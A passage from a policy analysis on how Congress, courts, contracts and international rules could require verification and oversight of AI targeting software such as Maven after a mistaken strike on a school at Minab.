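Section 1647 of the committee's version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to supervise the use of force, intervene in it and stop it. The Pentagon must train people to question and override the software. Systems must keep records of "target selection data and logic", and failures, unintended behaviour and near misses must go into a repository.

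The record-keeping requirement comes closest to a verification rule, because the Pentagon could interpret "target selection data" to include where each fact came from and when someone observed it. The repository may miss errors like the one at Minab, because when software repeats a wrong database entry, its maker can argue, as Palantir did, that the software did not fail. Congress could avoid this argument by defining an incident as any wrong target nomination, whatever its cause.

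The committee assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have new duties and far fewer people to carry them out.

The House proposal would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, to software that only advises people. The revised policy would cover operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The policy would therefore apply to Maven even when a person makes the final decision.

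Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He worries that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan, whereas a normal planning staff includes many specialists who check each other. That is a good reason to regulate planning software. But a reviewer does not need to understand every calculation inside a model to discover that its only evidence for a naval base is ten years old.

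The House text requires the Pentagon to address human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and intervention, but leaves the details to the department. "Traceability" could mean a full record of sources or only a log of who gave approval. The House also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The research and testing provisions of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) include a test and evaluation repository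 and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The targeting provisions described above come from the earlier House and Senate versions, and the negotiators could change or drop them.

### What Congress can see

The Pentagon must already brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It must also report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If it waives the directive for such a weapon, it has 30 days to send an unclassified notice giving the reason, a description of the system and the expected length of the waiver. Sensitive details can go in a classified annex.

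The annual reports and waiver notices concern autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon extended the directive to targeting software, Congress would have to extend the reports and notices to that software too, or it might never learn that a command had switched off a verification lock.

The defence act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies. But the assessments are not due until January 2028, 22 months after the Minab strike, and the act lets the Pentagon choose the performance standards.

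Lawmakers can use public hearings to question whether existing checks work. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Some of the most revealing answers would be numbers, such as how many approved targets rested on evidence more than 90 days old and how many wrong nominations reviewers caught in tests.

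Officials can delay answering legislators. On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings on the Minab strike within a week. Stewart and Ali report that the senators wanted an unclassified account, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing", and months later the findings were still secret.

A law can withhold part of a budget until a report arrives, whereas a letter carries no penalty. The law also has to be specific. Congress required the Pentagon to have a centre for civilian protection, and the Pentagon kept the centre but removed most of its staff. A verification law that required only "adequate review" could fail in the same way, so the law should set a maximum workload for each reviewer or require enough staff to complete the checks.

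### When a mistaken strike is a crime

Courts usually become involved after the harm is done, and a criminal court has to establish what a particular person knew. Just Security distinguishes between a violation of the law of war, a war crime and an individual's criminal responsibility. A strike can violate the law of war without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

An attack on a working school violates the rule of distinction, although the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. An attacker who fails to take feasible steps to verify the target commits a separate violation.

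A war crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prohibits "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects". An officer who aims at a building because the database lists it as a barracks intends to hit the building, but does not know that it is a school. According to Just Security, even gross negligence falls short of the intent and knowledge the statute requires. A trial at the court is unlikely in any case because the United States and Iran have not joined it. The American war crimes statute is also limited, in part because it excludes collateral damage.

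Recklessness falls between a mistake and an intentional attack, and whether it is enough for a war crime is disputed. The UN mission considered the Minab failure reckless. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing treated recklessness as sufficient for a war crime, but the Rome Statute generally requires more than recklessness.

Suppose commanders know that about 2 per cent of 1,000 target records are wrong. If nobody checks them, the commanders can expect around 20 mistaken attacks, but they do not know which buildings are affected. They have knowingly accepted a risk to civilians, yet a prosecutor could not prove from this alone that they knew a particular building was a school. The case would be much stronger if an officer had read the analyst's 2019 note. It would also be stronger if someone learned after the first missile that children were sheltering inside and could still have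 stopped the next one.

Prosecuting a superior under Article 28 of the Rome Statute does not avoid the problem, because the superior's forces must still have committed a crime. Military commanders can then be responsible if they knew or should have known about their forces' crimes and failed to act. Just Security also doubts that Article 28 would apply to Minab, but it uses a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors.

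### Dereliction of duty

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, offers a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- a service member had a duty
- that person knew about the duty, or reasonably should have known
- they failed to perform it, either wilfully or through negligence

Just Security argues that a court-martial would be possible over Minab if investigators could link the failure to update the record to a specific individual. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the person meant to attack a school.

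Holding any one person criminally responsible may be difficult because many people share the duty to check a target, and each could blame another. A written verification rule would make each person's duty clearer. If a reviewer certified two recent sources when the folder contained only one, or a commander signed an override without giving a reason, a prosecutor could identify what that person had failed to do.

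Article 92 covers only service members, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst or the defense secretary. The last officer to sign could also become a "moral crumple zone", punished for failures that began elsewhere.

### The state's duty to investigate

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations by its forces and, where appropriate, prosecute suspects. Just Security traces this duty to customary law and the Geneva Conventions. The Pentagon's manual and an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff impose similar requirements. The duty to investigate begins with a credible allegation, so the Pentagon was not allowed to wait for proof of a violation before investigating Minab.

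Just Security treats a thorough, independent and public investigation as a legal obligation, but the rules it cites are much clearer about the duty to investigate than about any duty to publish the results. A military can therefore claim to have met its obligation while keeping the report secret, which leaves other governments and the victims' families unable to judge whether the investigation was serious.

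West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that command and state responsibility are sufficient to keep people accountable when militaries use AI. West sees the practical task as giving commanders predictable systems, proper training and discipline. This argument counters the claim that AI leaves nobody legally responsible, but investigators still need a record of what the reviewer saw.

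### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier could limit how the military used its AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Just Security reports that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's proposed safeguards and, after Anthropic objected, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

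Voters cannot remove a software company as they can a government, so they may not want a company to decide which lawful operations their military can carry out. But the company knows its model's weaknesses and does not have to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have required anyone to verify the Minab target, because a person approved that strike.

The Pentagon has continued to look for alternatives. Basumallik and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the department 120 days to update its procurement procedures so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Having more suppliers reduces what any one of them can demand.

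### Verification terms in a contract

A contract could require the software to support verification without giving the supplier a veto over military operations. For example, it could require the software to record where evidence came from, lock incomplete target nominations and report every override to an outside inspector. The supplier could learn how often the software locks a nomination, but not which targets are involved.

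The Pentagon could ask for these features, or Congress could require them. The defence act for 2026 offers a precedent. It requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules or similar action. The Pentagon must also weigh the risks to national security against the drawbacks of slowing development. Verification terms would need a similar judgement, but the burden would fall mostly on the reviewers who had to find the missing evidence.

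Such terms would be more useful in a contract with Palantir than in one with a language model supplier. Palantir controls the screen on which users see and approve a nomination, while the model may receive only part of the target folder. Neither company can tell from its software alone whether a building is a school. Human Rights Watch warns that the way militaries license and contract for AI systems makes it harder to establish responsibility for violations.

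A supplier also has little incentive to report its best customer. If it found a breach, it could complain, go to court or end the contract, but suddenly withdrawing the software during a war could endanger soldiers and civilians. Sending the evidence automatically to an inspector would be safer and would not depend on the supplier's willingness to report its customer.

### International rules and decision support

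Article 57's duty to verify targets applies whatever technology an attacker uses, so decision support systems are already subject to binding law. The newer international processes could clarify how to follow that law, but not all of them cover these systems.

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern autonomous weapons. In a working paper for those talks, the United States and Canada described a system that an operator relies on to select and attack targets, without having identified a specific target before activating it. Maven falls outside that definition when a user chooses the building. A treaty based on that definition could ban some weapons without restricting AI-generated target lists. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch was still calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and it treated decision support as a separate problem.

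According to West, the Red Cross is among the organisations that want a person to take positive action to authorise a direct attack. This requirement would prevent a machine from attacking on its own, but nominal approval would satisfy it, because a single click is a positive action.

The United States has argued in the UN talks that the main issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That test is sensible for a weapon that might choose the wrong target, but it does not help when a missile hits the building its users selected and they are wrong about what is inside.

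The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers decision support, because its definition of AI includes systems that generate recommendations. The United States developed the declaration, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. They agreed that staff should take appropriate care, understand the limits of their systems and guard against automation bias. They also promised that the military's own personnel would be able to audit a system's methods and data sources.

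The declaration's promise about data sources could support a verification rule, but it concerns how developers build a system and does not require two sources for each target. The declaration is not legally binding, and the audits it describes are internal. Human Rights Watch criticises the declaration and statements from international summits on military AI for using abstract language about "responsibility" that can obscure states' existing duties.

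General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which could deal directly with software that recommends targets. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked governments to discuss how the duty to take precautions applies to AI, and to develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviewing attacks. It also wanted each government to explain in its military doctrine how it would continue to protect civilians. Participants in an informal exchange cannot inspect target folders or punish governments, but their discussions could lead to a shared definition of an independent source.

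Allies may have more practical influence. A government that provides intelligence or an air base could ask to see the origin and age of the evidence before supporting a strike, and it could refuse support without a new treaty. The attacking country might then use another base, so this would work best if several allies demanded the same evidence.

### Secrecy and flexibility

Militaries have good reasons not to publish their target folders. A list of sources could expose an informant or reveal that the attacker can read an enemy's messages. Even without the sources' names, the details of a confirmation rule could help an enemy get around it.

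A detailed law could also fit some situations badly or go out of date. Bill Bender, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning tools need legislative oversight "at a minimum", but he worried that restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the technology improved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put much more emphasis on pace in a January 2026 strategy memo, writing that "speed wins".

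Inspectors with security clearances could examine the folders without making them public. Suppose 5 per cent of a command's approvals lack the required second source. An inspector who checks 60 approvals at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This works because the inspector looks for broken procedures, which may be much more common than wrong targets. But the inspector must be able to trace the sources as well as count them.

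Congress and the public could receive totals instead. In a hypothetical month, a command might report 9,000 nominations of fixed sites, 700 blocked for missing or old evidence, 40 overrides and three wrong targets found by inspectors. Nobody could identify an agent or building from these figures. If overrides rose to 400 the next month, lawmakers would know to ask for the classified details. Totals from a small operation can still reveal sensitive information, so the Pentagon could delay publication or combine several months of data.

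Existing waiver notices combine a public explanation with a classified annex. Gillibrand's bill offers another compromise by allowing the Pentagon to delay some notices when immediate disclosure could harm national security. Such a delay needs a firm end date, because without one the Pentagon could avoid scrutiny until the war was over.

Congress could require by law that evidence be independent and current, but leave regulations to set how many days old it may be for each kind of object. A commander could override the rules in an emergency, and lawmakers could revise them in the next year's defence act. This would address much of Bender's concern without letting a command change the standard during a campaign.

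The inspectors would need protection from the people they inspect. If the defense secretary could dismiss them or close their office, the secretary might do so when their work became inconvenient. Congress could reduce that risk by placing some of them in the Government Accountability Office, which works for lawmakers, and by giving them a legal right to see the logs.
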